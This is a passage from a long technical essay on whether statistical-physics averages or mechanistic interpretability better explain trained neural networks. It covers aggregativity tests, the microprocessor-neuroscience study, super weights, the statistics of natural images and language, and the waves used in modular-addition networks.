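The analogy between lazy training and elastic bending works less well for memory. A steel ruler springs back from an elastic bend and keeps no trace of it, whereas a lazily trained network keeps its new weights, and everything it has learned, when training stops. Trained spring networks make the mismatch clearer because their learning is plastic. Training changes the springs' natural lengths, and the finished network then responds elastically to a small push. In these materials, the elastic regime is where the learned behavior is used, while lazy training is a way of learning.

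Physicists had a good theory of elasticity about a century before they understood why metals bend permanently. They could average over the atoms in an elastic solid because the atoms keep their neighbours. To explain permanent bending, they had to discover dislocations, which are defects that move through a crystal as it deforms. Theorists likewise understand lazy training much better than rich training. If rich training has a counterpart to dislocations, averaging over all the neurons could hide it, as treating metals as perfect crystals once hid dislocations.

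## Whether a trained network is more like a gas or a machine

Part of the fourth premise is that networks lack the simplicity that lets averages explain a gas. To test this, we need a way to tell when averages are enough, and it has to work for programs as well as for solids and gases.

### Weaver's billiard table

In *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1948) sorted scientific problems by the kind of complexity they involve. Problems of simplicity have only a few variables, like the path of one ball across a billiard table. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculation is already hopeless in practice, although every collision obeys the same laws. With millions of balls, it becomes easier again because we can calculate averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second or how far a ball typically rolls between collisions. Weaver called these many-ball cases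 problems of disorganised complexity.

Averages work on the crowded table only because the balls move in random directions. If someone lines them up along one rail and sends them straight at the opposite rail, they never collide with each other, and only those two rails take any impacts. The derivation of the gas law assumed that no direction is special. That assumption fails here, even though there are as many balls as before and they move just as fast.

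Weaver's remaining class is organised complexity, where many factors depend on each other as parts of a whole. One of his examples is a poison whose mirror-image molecule is harmless. Both molecules contain the same atoms, so counting atoms won't explain the difference. Weaver insisted that organisation defines this class much more than the number of variables does. We therefore can't classify a neural network by its billions of weights alone.

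These are classes of problems, and the same object can pose more than one kind. A life insurer can predict how many of its customers will die this year without knowing why any of them will, but a doctor treating one of those customers faces a problem of organised complexity.

### Which parts can change places

"Helter-skelter" is too vague a word to apply to a network. The philosopher Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity*, offers a sharper test. Wimsatt treats emergence, in the sense of depending on how the parts are organised, as a failure of "aggregativity". A fully aggregative property meets four conditions:

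- It stays the same when similar parts change places.
- It changes only in amount when the system gains or loses parts.
- It stays the same when someone takes the system apart and regroups the pieces.
- The parts neither help nor hinder each other, so their contributions simply add up.

Mass meets all four conditions, but volume doesn't quite, because half a litre of water mixed with half a litre of alcohol makes slightly less than a litre. A property can also meet the conditions for one way of dividing a system into parts and fail them for another.

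Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

Here wᵢ is the list of weights coming into neuron i, σ is the fixed curve, and aᵢ is the weight on the neuron's output. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the sum. The output also stays the same if we duplicate every neuron, or split the neurons into equal groups and average the groups' outputs. The network's output for any given input is therefore aggregative over neurons. It depends only on their distribution, meaning the fraction of them that have each combination of w and a. Mean-field theories of wide networks rely on this.

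The result differs if we treat individual weights as the parts. Take two neurons and a σ that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Let the first neuron have w = 1 and a = 2, and the second w = −1 and a = −2. The network then computes f(x) = x. Swapping the two neurons doesn't change f, but swapping only their output weights gives f(x) = −x.

A trained network only partly resembles a gas, even if we treat its neurons as the molecules. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature and the mass of the molecules determine the whole distribution of speeds. But training can produce endlessly many distributions of neurons, and what the network computes depends on which one it produces.

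In a network with more layers, the connections between layers matter as well. Let W₁ and W₂ be the first two tables of weights, φ the fixed curve, and P a table that reorders the neurons of the first layer. If each neuron's outgoing connections move with it, then

W₂P⁻¹φ(PW₁x) = W₂φ(W₁x)

and we have only relabelled the neurons. If the neurons move and the outgoing connections stay where they were, the next layer receives W₂φ(PW₁x). A neuron that used to read from an ear detector may now read from a shell detector. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and usually only one of them suits the next layer.

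Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried a shuffle of this kind on a small network that had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 points on average, and a player making random moves scored 148. When they shuffled the weights among the connections, the network scored 129.

Shuffling the weights of an untrained network would hardly affect it. The weights are independent random numbers, so a shuffled set is just as typical as the original, and the statistics that physicists calculate for such networks stay the same. By Wimsatt's test, a network starts out much like a gas, and training organises it. This may be one reason physicists' theories work best for lazy networks.

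Wimsatt also warns that approximations can make a system look more aggregative than it is. Suppose one amplifier doubles a voltage but can't put out more than 5 volts, and another multiplies it by ten but can't put out more than 50. A signal of 0.1 volts becomes 2 volts whichever amplifier comes first. A signal of 1 volt becomes 20 volts if the doubling comes first and only 5 if it comes second. An engineer who tested the pair only with weak signals would conclude that the order makes no difference, and linear theories of networks carry a similar risk.

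Some aggregate statistics do depend on how a network is organised. In *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, Li (2025) built a second version of each network, with the same neurons and weights but with signals running both ways, as in Hopfield's memory. Li sampled 1,000 states of this version at each of a range of temperatures and measured how much they overlapped. At low temperatures, the states overlapped far more if the original network had been trained. Li also compared two stages in the training of a network that told handwritten zeros from ones. Both stages had the same loss, accuracy above 99.9 per cent and similar-looking histograms of weights, but their overlaps differed clearly. Shuffling the weights leaves the histogram unchanged, whereas the overlap, like a structure-sensitive property of a metal, depends on their arrangement. Li's method also describes one particular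 network, which the sceptic's second premise seems to rule out, but it doesn't show what that network does.

### Studying a microprocessor as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that is certainly organised, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Engineers understand it completely, so Jonas and Kording could check their findings against how it actually works. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors in enough detail to simulate it running games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of an animal, and each switching transistor as a firing nerve cell.

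Given a chip's wiring diagram, a program that sorts cells into types by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one.

They then damaged the transistors one at a time, by jamming each in the "on" position, and checked whether the console still drew the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so a neuroscientist who concluded from these results that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors would be wrong. Similarly, a typewriter with a broken X key can't write "taxi" but can write "bus", even though the X key isn't specific to the word "taxi".

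Next, they looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated. But when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any coordination, the distribution of how many transistors switched together changed drastically. Logic circuits can easily produce coordination across a group even when pairs are uncorrelated. For example, an adder's sum digit is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are coin tosses, knowing one of them doesn't help in guessing the sum digit, so every pair among these three signals is uncorrelated. Yet only four of their eight possible combinations ever occur, because the rule for adding relates all three signals at once.

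They also averaged the switching over whole regions of the chip, much as brain scanners average over many cells, and measured how strongly the average fluctuated at each frequency. The result was roughly a power law, which researchers who find one in a brain often take as a sign that the brain is near a critical point. It is hard to believe that a games console is near one, and the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation.

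Some findings were correct. One method picked out signals that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Another showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, however, this second method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

None of this came close to what engineering students learn about a processor. They learn that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuits that carry it out, and moves on to the next instruction. This explanation is in terms of modules made of many transistors. Most of the methods examined either single transistors or the average activity of a region, and it is hard to describe how the chip works at either level.

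The study only partly supports sceptics about physics, because it damaged one part at a time, which is a mechanist's method. Interpretability researchers use the same method when they silence a neuron.

There are also good reasons not to treat the study as a final verdict on any of the methods. Jonas and Kording advise caution in generalising from chips to brains. They simulated only the first seconds of each game, which involve many kinds of computation at once. They think the effects of damaging the chip would have been easier to interpret if it had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and that anyone who knew chips contain adders could have searched for one. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation and research hospital, points out in its account of the study that they did not try some of neuroscience's methods.

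Fakhar and Hilgetag blame the practice of damaging parts one at a time. When they silenced one neuron in their game-playing network, along with all 11 of its connections, the score hardly changed. But when they cut only that neuron's connection to itself, the score fell more than after any other single cut. These results don't give a sensible ranking of the parts, so they damaged the network in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, which is the average difference the part makes across the combinations.

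Suppose either of two neurons is enough for a score of 100. Removing one at a time changes nothing, so both look useless. But if we add them to a damaged network in random order, whichever comes first raises the score by 100 and the other adds nothing, so each has an average contribution, or Shapley value, of 50. By this measure, the neuron that had seemed unimportant in the game-playing network was the most important, mainly because of its connection to itself. Averaging let the researchers find this neuron, but to learn what it does, they had to study the connections. The crucial ones let two neurons inhibit themselves and each other.

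Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks a trained network would be a better test case than a chip, because its units are more like nerve cells and nobody knows in advance how it works. Researchers who already know the answer may steer a method towards it and then credit the method with the discovery. Lindsay says they should instead test whatever explanation the method suggests with further experiments on the network. Some of neuroscience's assumptions have already failed such tests. For example, neuroscientists long assumed that a cell responding strongly to one kind of stimulus must be important for processing it, but in artificial networks this selectivity mattered much less than expected and sometimes went with worse performance.

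### Engines and 175 billion weights

In July 2026, people on the forum LessWrong argued about the gas comparison. One of them disputed the claim that humans can't secure a table of 175 billion numbers, the size of the language model GPT-3, because the same reasoning would imply that nobody could secure an engine containing 10²³ gas molecules. Engines work, on this view, because large collections often obey laws far simpler than a list of their members. Another participant replied that a single weight, or a small fraction of the weights, can have an outsized effect on a network's behaviour, while no molecule has such an effect on a gas. When someone suggested that a network with extremely sensitive weights would train badly, the reply was that "super weights" exist.

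In an average over n similar parts, each part contributes about 1/n of the total. Removing one of 10,000 similar neurons from the single-layer network above changes its output by about 0.01 per cent. This holds only if no neuron contributes vastly more than the others.

Researchers knew that some networks have such vulnerable points years before they found the super weights. In 2019, Adnan Rakin and co-workers reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 70 per cent to 0.1 per cent by flipping 13 carefully chosen bits of the 93 million that stored its weights. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered it by less than one percentage point. Mengxia Yu and co-workers identified the super weights in 2024, when they set a single weight to zero in a language model with 7 billion weights. The model could no longer produce sensible text, and its loss per token rose by about 7, which means that it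 typically gave the correct next token a thousandth of its former probability. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did little harm. In 2025, Jingkai Guo and co-workers published an attack that pushed several language models below chance on a multiple-choice test by flipping one bit in each. The altered weight still had an unremarkable value.

There is equally strong evidence that trained networks are robust to changes in their weights. In 2023, Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed more than 100 billion weights from language models of about GPT-3's size with little effect on the loss. Networks also tolerate rounding, which is a form of noise. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram rounded the weights of a network with only about 100 weights to a limited set of values, and the network still roughly computed its function.

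Pruning gives the comparison with a gas less support than it seems to. Frantar and Alistarh's program chose which weights to remove and adjusted the others to compensate, so their result shows that many weights are dispensable, but not that they are interchangeable, as the molecules of a gas are. Machines have dispensable parts too. About 45 per cent of the microprocessor's transistors made no difference to any of the three games. The chip differs more from the networks in how many of its parts are critical. Disabling any one of some 44 per cent of the transistors stopped every game, whereas very few single weights can cripple a large language model. Networks withstand random damage much better than the chip does, but they are much more vulnerable than a gas to damage aimed at particular parts.

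The dispute about sensitivity is partly a misunderstanding. Training works only if small changes to the weights usually change the loss only slightly. Setting a very large weight to zero is a large change, so super weights are compatible with smooth training. A small change can also flip the label of a borderline photograph while leaving the average loss almost the same. In a chatbot, a rounding error that changes one word may change the rest of the reply, because each word becomes part of the input for the next.

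Other participants questioned the comparison for different reasons. Anyone with a copy of a network can easily measure and change each weight, which is impossible with the molecules of a gas. Chemical engineers keep conditions uniform because they want a uniform product, whereas people want AI systems that adapt to many contexts. One participant thought that predicting a model's behaviour was more like predicting the weather than calculating how much heat the whole Earth radiates. Physicists can estimate that heat from the sunlight the Earth absorbs, but they can't use the estimate to forecast whether it will rain on a given day.

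The person who brought up the engine ended up defending the modest claim that having many weights doesn't make a network incomprehensible. The things worth studying are probably at a much higher level than single weights, as pressure is compared with single molecules. That seems right, but a mechanist can agree, since features and circuits are also above the level of single weights.

### The right variables

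The theoretical physicist Daniel Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, gives a more exact account of what makes physics simple, by counting how many numbers a theory needs. Take 100 spins. If every possible group of them could interact with a strength of its own, the theory would need about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, or roughly 10³⁰. Nobody could measure them all, and measuring some would be no help in predicting the rest. Physical theories avoid this through a series of restrictions:

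- If spins interact only in pairs, the theory needs 4,950 numbers.
- If they also sit on a square grid and interact only with their neighbours, it needs about 200.
- If every neighbouring pair also interacts with the same strength, it needs one.

Roberts calls the general principle sparsity, meaning that a theory has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are experiments it can predict.

A trained network described by its weights is unlike a gas, because training sets each weight separately. GPT-3's weights fill about 700 gigabytes. Anyone with that file could compute the model's reply to any prompt, but Roberts says they would be "in trouble" if asked to explain it. He compares this to having a map of all the connections in someone's brain and wanting to know what the person would say, when it would be easier to ask them. Roberts concludes that the weights are the wrong variables, and he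 expects that better ones exist.

His reason is the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns all the tasks a learner could face. Nine black or white pixels can form 512 pictures, and there are about 10¹⁵⁴ ways to sort these into two classes. Averaged over all of these ways, no learning method does better than guessing on pictures it hasn't seen. Real networks do much better on real tasks, so they must exploit some structure. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that people can describe this structure briefly.

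Roberts proposes using the correlations between a network's responses to different inputs as the variables. In general, a description would need a number for every possible group of inputs. In an infinitely wide network, pairs are enough, so 1,000 inputs require about 500,000 numbers instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Infinitely wide networks are lazy, however, so Roberts finds them too simple. Correcting for finite width adds groups of four inputs, and the size of the correction depends on the network's depth divided by its width. When this ratio is close to zero, the network learns no features, and when it is large, networks with different random starts behave very differently. Successful networks have ratios in between, where Roberts's theory can describe how features form while remaining fairly sparse.

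These correlations are averages over random starting weights, so they can't show why GPT-3 in particular gave a certain reply. Roberts likens calculating them to opening the black box of deep learning, which goes too far. The theory may still explain why networks of a certain shape can learn features at all.

### Networks that just happen to work

Wolfram, a physicist who runs a software company, doubts that the right variables usually exist. He studied systems simpler than neural networks. In one, a row of black and white cells changes step by step. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its neighbours', according to one of two fixed rules, and the choice of rule can vary by cell and step. A program starts with some arrangement of the rules, switches the rule at a random place and step, and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

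This crude form of training found arrangements that made a pattern last for exactly 50 steps and, in a similar system, arrangements that computed a chosen mathematical function. Different runs found different arrangements, and Wolfram could recognise no procedure in most of them. The 50-step problem has a neat solution, which is to put a single instance of the second rule in the right place, but the random search normally missed it.

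He concludes that training picks, from an enormous stock of complicated computations, one that happens to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism. He compares the outcome to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, whose pattern has no explanation beyond which stones were available. His conclusion draws on an idea he calls computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run every step. A planet's orbit is different, because we can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without following it day by day.

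If Wolfram is right, the mechanists have as serious a problem as the physicists. They could list every step of a network's computation but could not give a shorter explanation of how it works. The physicists would still have their smooth curves, since he agrees that large systems show regularities in aggregate. But he suspects that these regularities may be like brain waves recorded from the scalp, which need not reveal anything about how the brain processes information.

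Wolfram's evidence is thin for such a sweeping conclusion, because the systems he studied were small and he judged them mainly by looking at pictures. Recordings of the microprocessor's transistors also look bewildering, yet the chip can be explained. Researchers found the 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small by experiment, which is a counterexample to the strongest form of his view. Wolfram himself accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" in which a shorter description works, and he says that scientific laws come from such pockets. It is uncertain how much of a large network they cover, and whether they include the behaviour that people want explained.

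Lindsay accepts that nobody can guarantee a satisfying explanation of every trained network. She still thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activities, and if a long search failed to find one, that would be an important discovery about brains as well. Some neuroscientists already advise their colleagues to stop looking for such descriptions and study the architecture, objective and learning rule that produce a brain or a network. These are the subjects of the physics of learning, so if the mechanists' search failed, the physicists' account of training might be the best general explanation available.

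## Whether the explanation lies in the data

Many results in the physics of learning hold almost regardless of the training data. For instance, the rule for reusing a small network's learning rate on a large one should work equally well for photographs, chess games and gibberish. Sceptics object that such results therefore can't explain abilities that a network gains only from meaningful data, such as recognising a rabbit.

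A defender of statistical physics can reply that some of its theories do take account of the data. Mean-field theories of wide networks take the distribution of the data as an input, and their predictions change with it. In a deep linear network, the strengths of the components in the data determine the order in which the network learns them. A sceptic can answer that these theories add no understanding of the data itself. They turn one distribution into another, usually using only coarse features of the data, such as averages and smoothness, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes meaningful text from random letters.

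The reply is fair, but it would apply to much of physics. Newton's mechanics works for any arrangement of planets and moons, so an astronomer explaining eclipses has to add the Moon's size and distance from the Earth. If someone could say what is special about real data, theories of learning might then explain what networks do with it.

### Learning theory without assumptions about the data

The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue, mainly about photographs, that networks do well on new pictures because pictures have a special statistical structure, which the networks learn to exploit during training. Batterman helped develop the account of minimal models, and Woodward helped develop the account of explaining things by what would change them.

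They contrast this with classical statistical learning theory, which assumes only that the training examples and the new ones come from the same source. The theory limits how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit on the extra error is

√(d/n)

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the network's capacity, the size of the largest set of examples it could fit however they were labeled. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples, the error rate can rise by at most about 10 percentage points. With a capacity of a million and 50,000 examples, the limit is about 450 percentage points, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

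The theory's guarantees are weak because they have to hold for the worst possible data. Real data are much easier to learn from, as the experiment with scrambled labels suggests. A referee objected that one could redescribe any helpful feature of the data as a restriction on what the network will learn. Batterman and Woodward answer that the network, including any preference it has for smooth functions, is the same whether the labels are scrambled or true, so the difference in the results must come from the data. They also cite 2022 comparisons on tabular data, where neighbouring entries needn't be similar in the way neighbouring pixels are. Deep networks did worse there than decision-tree methods.

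### The statistics of photographs

In the 1990s Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek, the physicist who later asked what the order parameter was, photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. They measured how much the brightness varied at each spatial frequency k, which is low for broad features such as tree trunks and high for fine ones such as leaves. The power at frequency k followed the law

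S(k) = A/k^(2−η)

where A is a constant and η was about 0.19. Doubling the frequency therefore cut the power about 3.5-fold. In random noise, the power is the same at every frequency.

A power law has no special scale, so a close-up and a wide shot should have the same statistics. Ruderman and Bialek checked this by averaging the pixels in square blocks up to 32 pixels wide. After they adjusted for overall contrast, the distribution of brightness had the same shape at every block size, with more extreme values than a bell curve. If the pixels had been independent, averages over 1,024 of them would have followed a bell curve closely. Ruderman also converted every pixel to either black or white, which removes most of the information about brightness, and η rose only to 0.20.

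To explain the power law, Ruderman imagined someone dropping cardboard cut-outs of random sizes on the ground, each painted its own shade of grey. The shades at two points are correlated only if the points lie on the same cut-out. To find out how often they do, look down through the pile from the top. The first cut-out that covers either point settles the matter, because the points share an object if it covers both and don't if it covers only one. So

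P_same = p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

where p₂ is the chance that a cut-out covers both points and p₁ the chance that it covers exactly one. If p₂ is 3 per cent and p₁ is 1 per cent, the points share an object three times in four. As the points move apart, P_same falls as a power law, provided that the apparent sizes of the objects follow a suitable power law too. This is a mechanism for the regularity, but its parts are objects in the world, and it would work the same way if nobody had ever built a neural network.

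Noam Levi and Yaron Oz found a similar regularity in standard training sets, including handwritten digits and photographs of animals and vehicles. They identified patterns of pixels that vary together and ranked them by how much variance each accounts for. In every set, the variance of the i-th pattern fell roughly as i^(−1−α), with α no greater than ½. In uncorrelated noise, all the patterns have about the same variance. Batterman and Woodward add that the weights of trained networks develop heavy-tailed spectra like those of the data, although researchers dispute both the fit and the cause of those tails.

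These regularities show that photographs are far from random, but they don't explain how networks classify them. Batterman and Woodward infer from the contrast with noise that classification requires more than averages and pair correlations. That doesn't follow, because Levi and Oz also generated artificial data with pair correlations and no further structure, and these data had the same kind of power-law spectrum. Digits and photographs share this spectrum too, so it can't separate rabbits from turtles. In the experiment with scrambled labels, scrambling removes the statistical difference between the classes, and the network no longer generalises even though the pictures and their spectrum are unchanged.

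### From pairs of pixels to triples

Batterman, Woodward and the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch looked for such differences in images of handwritten digits. They converted each 28-by-28-pixel image to black and white and calculated, for each digit, how often two pixels separated by a given shift were both white. These frequencies are the same correlation functions that describe composite materials, with white pixels in place of the conductor. Maps of the frequencies did little to separate the digits. When they also required a third pixel, at a fixed shift from the first, to be white, the maps for sevens and fours began to look different.

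Pair statistics can fail to distinguish different shapes, such as a 6 and a 9. A 9 is roughly a 6 rotated by 180 degrees. This rotation keeps each pair of white pixels the same distance apart and along a line in the same direction, so the pair statistics do not change. Triples of pixels can distinguish the two digits because a triangle rotated by 180 degrees points the opposite way.

Batterman and Woodward conclude that higher-order correlations are sufficient to tell the digits apart. Their maps support this only weakly, because each map is an average over all the images of a digit and the two compared the maps by eye. A better test would be to classify individual images from their triples and count the mistakes. Even a perfect score would not show whether networks use the triples.

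### Which statistics networks learn first

Stronger evidence on that point comes from Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They begin with a single neuron that sorts examples into two classes, and expand its training equation in powers of the weights. At the lowest order, the weights w point along the difference m between the averages of the two classes. At the next order, they become

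w ∝ C⁻¹m

where C is the covariance within the classes. The neuron now gives less weight to measurements that vary a lot within each class. The following term adds nothing new, and the one after it brings in correlations among four inputs at a time.

Suppose rabbits and turtles differ by 2 units on average in each of two independent measurements, which follow bell curves with variances of 1 and 4 within each class. A rule based on the averages alone weights both measurements equally and gets about 19 per cent of the animals wrong. A rule that also uses the variances gives the less variable measurement four times the weight and gets about 13 per cent wrong.

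This expansion doesn't carry over to larger networks, so Refinetti and colleagues tested those with altered copies of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the same image network from the same starting weights on the originals and on each copy, and always tested it on real photographs. For a while, training on a copy worked just as well:

- With random pictures that had the right averages and covariances for each class, the accuracy matched for about 50 training steps.
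- With pictures from an image-generating network that captured some higher-order statistics, it matched for about 1,000 steps.
- With more realistic pictures from a better generator, it matched for about 2,000 steps.

On Woodward's account, this experiment is much better evidence than a shared power law, because the researchers changed the statistics of the data without changing the network. The order was also the same in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It held for a network that had already trained on another set of photographs, so random starting weights can't fully explain it.

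The experiment separates averages and covariances from everything else, but it can't cleanly separate three-way correlations from four-way ones. Any distribution with genuine three-way correlations also has higher-order ones, so a copy that matches the data up to three-way correlations must have some structure beyond them. The copies probably also differed from the originals in their three-way correlations, but the accuracies stayed close long after the network had begun to use more than covariances. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of the higher-order structure matters at that stage.

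The reason for the order is also uncertain. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur often, and that patterns with simple statistics occur more often, either in nature or because of how we collect data. One could test this with artificial data in which the most common patterns involve three pixels and the rare ones involve two.

### The same statistics through different computations

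In an early version of their paper, Batterman and Woodward wrote that we can gain insight into why networks succeed "without having to provide a detailed account of their inner workings". They removed this sentence from the later version but still distinguish why networks in general work on new pictures from why a particular network makes its decisions. They accept that the statistics networks use may be too complicated to translate into human categories.

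We can test the claim on two tiny networks. Let a picture have just two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each white (+1) or black (−1), and let the task be to output +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. If white and black are equally common in both classes, neither pixel is any help alone, and a network has to use the correlation between them. Network A computes

|x₁ + x₂| − 1

and network B computes

1 − |x₁ − x₂|

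A and B are both always right. Each absolute value takes two neurons. In A, one responds to a pair of white pixels and the other to a pair of black ones. In B, the neurons respond to edges, one to white followed by black and the other to the reverse. Silencing a neuron therefore makes A fail on one kind of matching pair and B fail on one kind of mismatched pair.

Batterman and Woodward's claim passes this test for the question they ask. Both networks succeed on new pictures because the new pictures contain the same correlation as the old ones, and we don't need to know which network we have. This doesn't explain what each neuron does or what happens after damage. It also explains generalisation only to new examples of the same kind as the training data. Given two mid-grey pixels, with x₁ = x₂ = 0, network A outputs −1 and network B outputs +1, and we couldn't have used any statistic of black-and-white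 pictures to predict which output we would get.

Real networks pose the same problem. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, while a vision transformer cuts it into patches and compares them. Refinetti and colleagues found that both learned the same statistics in the same order. Batterman and Woodward go further than this evidence allows when they say that the inner workings of networks implement something like the correlation-function method of materials science. A network with an ear detector would also be sensitive to correlations among the pixels of an ear, without calculating any correlation function.

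### Statistics of language

Researchers have found much the same order of learning in language models. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) used artificial text to test the Pythia language models at many points in their training. The text had realistic frequencies of single tokens (unigrams) or adjacent pairs (bigrams) but no other structure. The models learned the frequencies of single tokens first, then those of pairs. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) applies the experiment with altered copies to text and reports that transformers gradually learn interactions among larger groups of tokens.

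A later comparison, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), found that larger models move further from the simple statistics than smaller ones. But late in training, the simple statistics still influenced the models, which gave common words a higher probability than the preceding words justified.

However, transformers don't learn every kind of statistics well. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that they learned artificial languages with arbitrary probabilities for each next symbol less well than programs that simply count. This resembles the result for tables and supports Batterman and Woodward's view that a network's success depends on how well it matches the structure of its data.

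The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues provides the most exact link between language and learning. It predicts the scaling exponent for data, γ/(2β), from two measurements of the text. γ is the rate at which uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer, and β is the rate at which correlations between tokens fall with distance. For children's stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of about 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, 0.265 and 0.94 give about 0.141. Doubling the data should then cut the loss above its floor by about 12 per cent for the stories and 9 per cent for the articles. They estimated γ with trained networks, but several kinds of network and a program based on counting gave curves that agreed, so γ seems to be a property of the text rather than of the networks used to measure it.

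The exponent still depends on the learning machine as well as the text. The formula assumes that the network quickly learns to use all the tokens within reach, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks and for methods with fixed features. Their tests reached contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models handle more than 100,000. They also cite Maissam Barkeshli and co-workers, who found power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks, even though the data had no explicit power law. Power laws in the data may therefore not be the only source of scaling laws.

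One could also ask why language has these statistics. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives neural scaling from word frequencies, through the growth of vocabulary and then the amount of information in long stretches of text. The derivation depends heavily on the step from vocabulary to information. Miller's random typing monkey also produces Zipf's law, but its earlier letters don't help predict the next one. A network reading letter by letter would therefore have nothing left to learn once it had learned how often the monkey hits each key. The paper does not explain why the information in real language grows as a power law.

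### The call for a theory of data

The commenter on *Quick paper review* who thought the answers must lie in the data also argued from the no-free-lunch theorems that a language model's ability to generalise must reflect structure shared by its training data and the new task. LawrenceC replied that, by the same theorems, the learner's biases are just as necessary, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. LawrenceC also asked why we should expect a theory of data to be more useful in practice than the theories of training that had disappointed the commenter.

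Simon and colleagues think that both theories are necessary, and they count a theory of natural data as part of learning mechanics. They suspect that networks often learn from a small set of statistics, and they ask which statistics these are and whether they differ between networks and between stages of training. Refinetti and colleagues have partly answered the question about stages, at least for small photographs.

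The experiments support this position. The same network stops generalising when the labels are scrambled. Earlier work by Cagnetta and others found that a shallow network fails to learn an artificial language with a simple grammar that a deep network can learn. By Woodward's standard, the data and the learner are both part of the explanation, so it makes little sense to ask which one the explanation lies in.

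A theory of data would still fill a gap. The commenter's example was that writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows a principled way to work this out given only a loss function for each task. Until someone does, theorists can't predict from the data alone which new tasks a network's training will help it with.

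## Cases where statistical theory recovers a mechanism

For most tasks, nobody can predict a network's internal computation from the data. Addition on a clock face is an exception. Interpretability researchers analysed networks that had learned it and found an algorithm, and physicists then derived the main part of that algorithm from a theory of averages. This derivation is the best evidence against the sceptic's second premise, that statistical physics yields only relations among aggregate statistics.

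### Adding with waves

Addition modulo P works like a clock whose hours run from 0 to P − 1. On a seven-hour clock, 5 + 4 = 2, because the hand passes 6 and starts again from 0. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The trained networks treated each number as an angle, so that adding numbers became a matter of adding angles. On the seven-hour clock, with ω = 2π/7, the algorithm for 5 + 4 goes as follows:

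1. Look up the waves for each number. Here cos 5ω = −0.22, sin 5ω = −0.97, cos 4ω = −0.90 and sin 4ω = −0.43.
2. Multiply them to get the waves for the sum. The cosine is cos 5ω·cos 4ω − sin 5ω·sin 4ω = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and a similar formula gives 0.97 for the sine.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos ω(5 + 4 − c), which is just a weighted sum of the two numbers from step 2.
4. Pick the answer with the highest score.

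| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The cosine reaches 1 only when 9 − c is a multiple of 7, so the winner is 2.

With 113 hours, a single wave would score the right answer only about 0.0015 higher than the best wrong answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely therefore used five waves, with ω = 2πk/113 and k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because all five peak together only at the right answer.

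Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss sharply, but removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 roughly followed a formula containing a single frequency. Replacing them with the formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent and didn't affect accuracy. The account therefore matches the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

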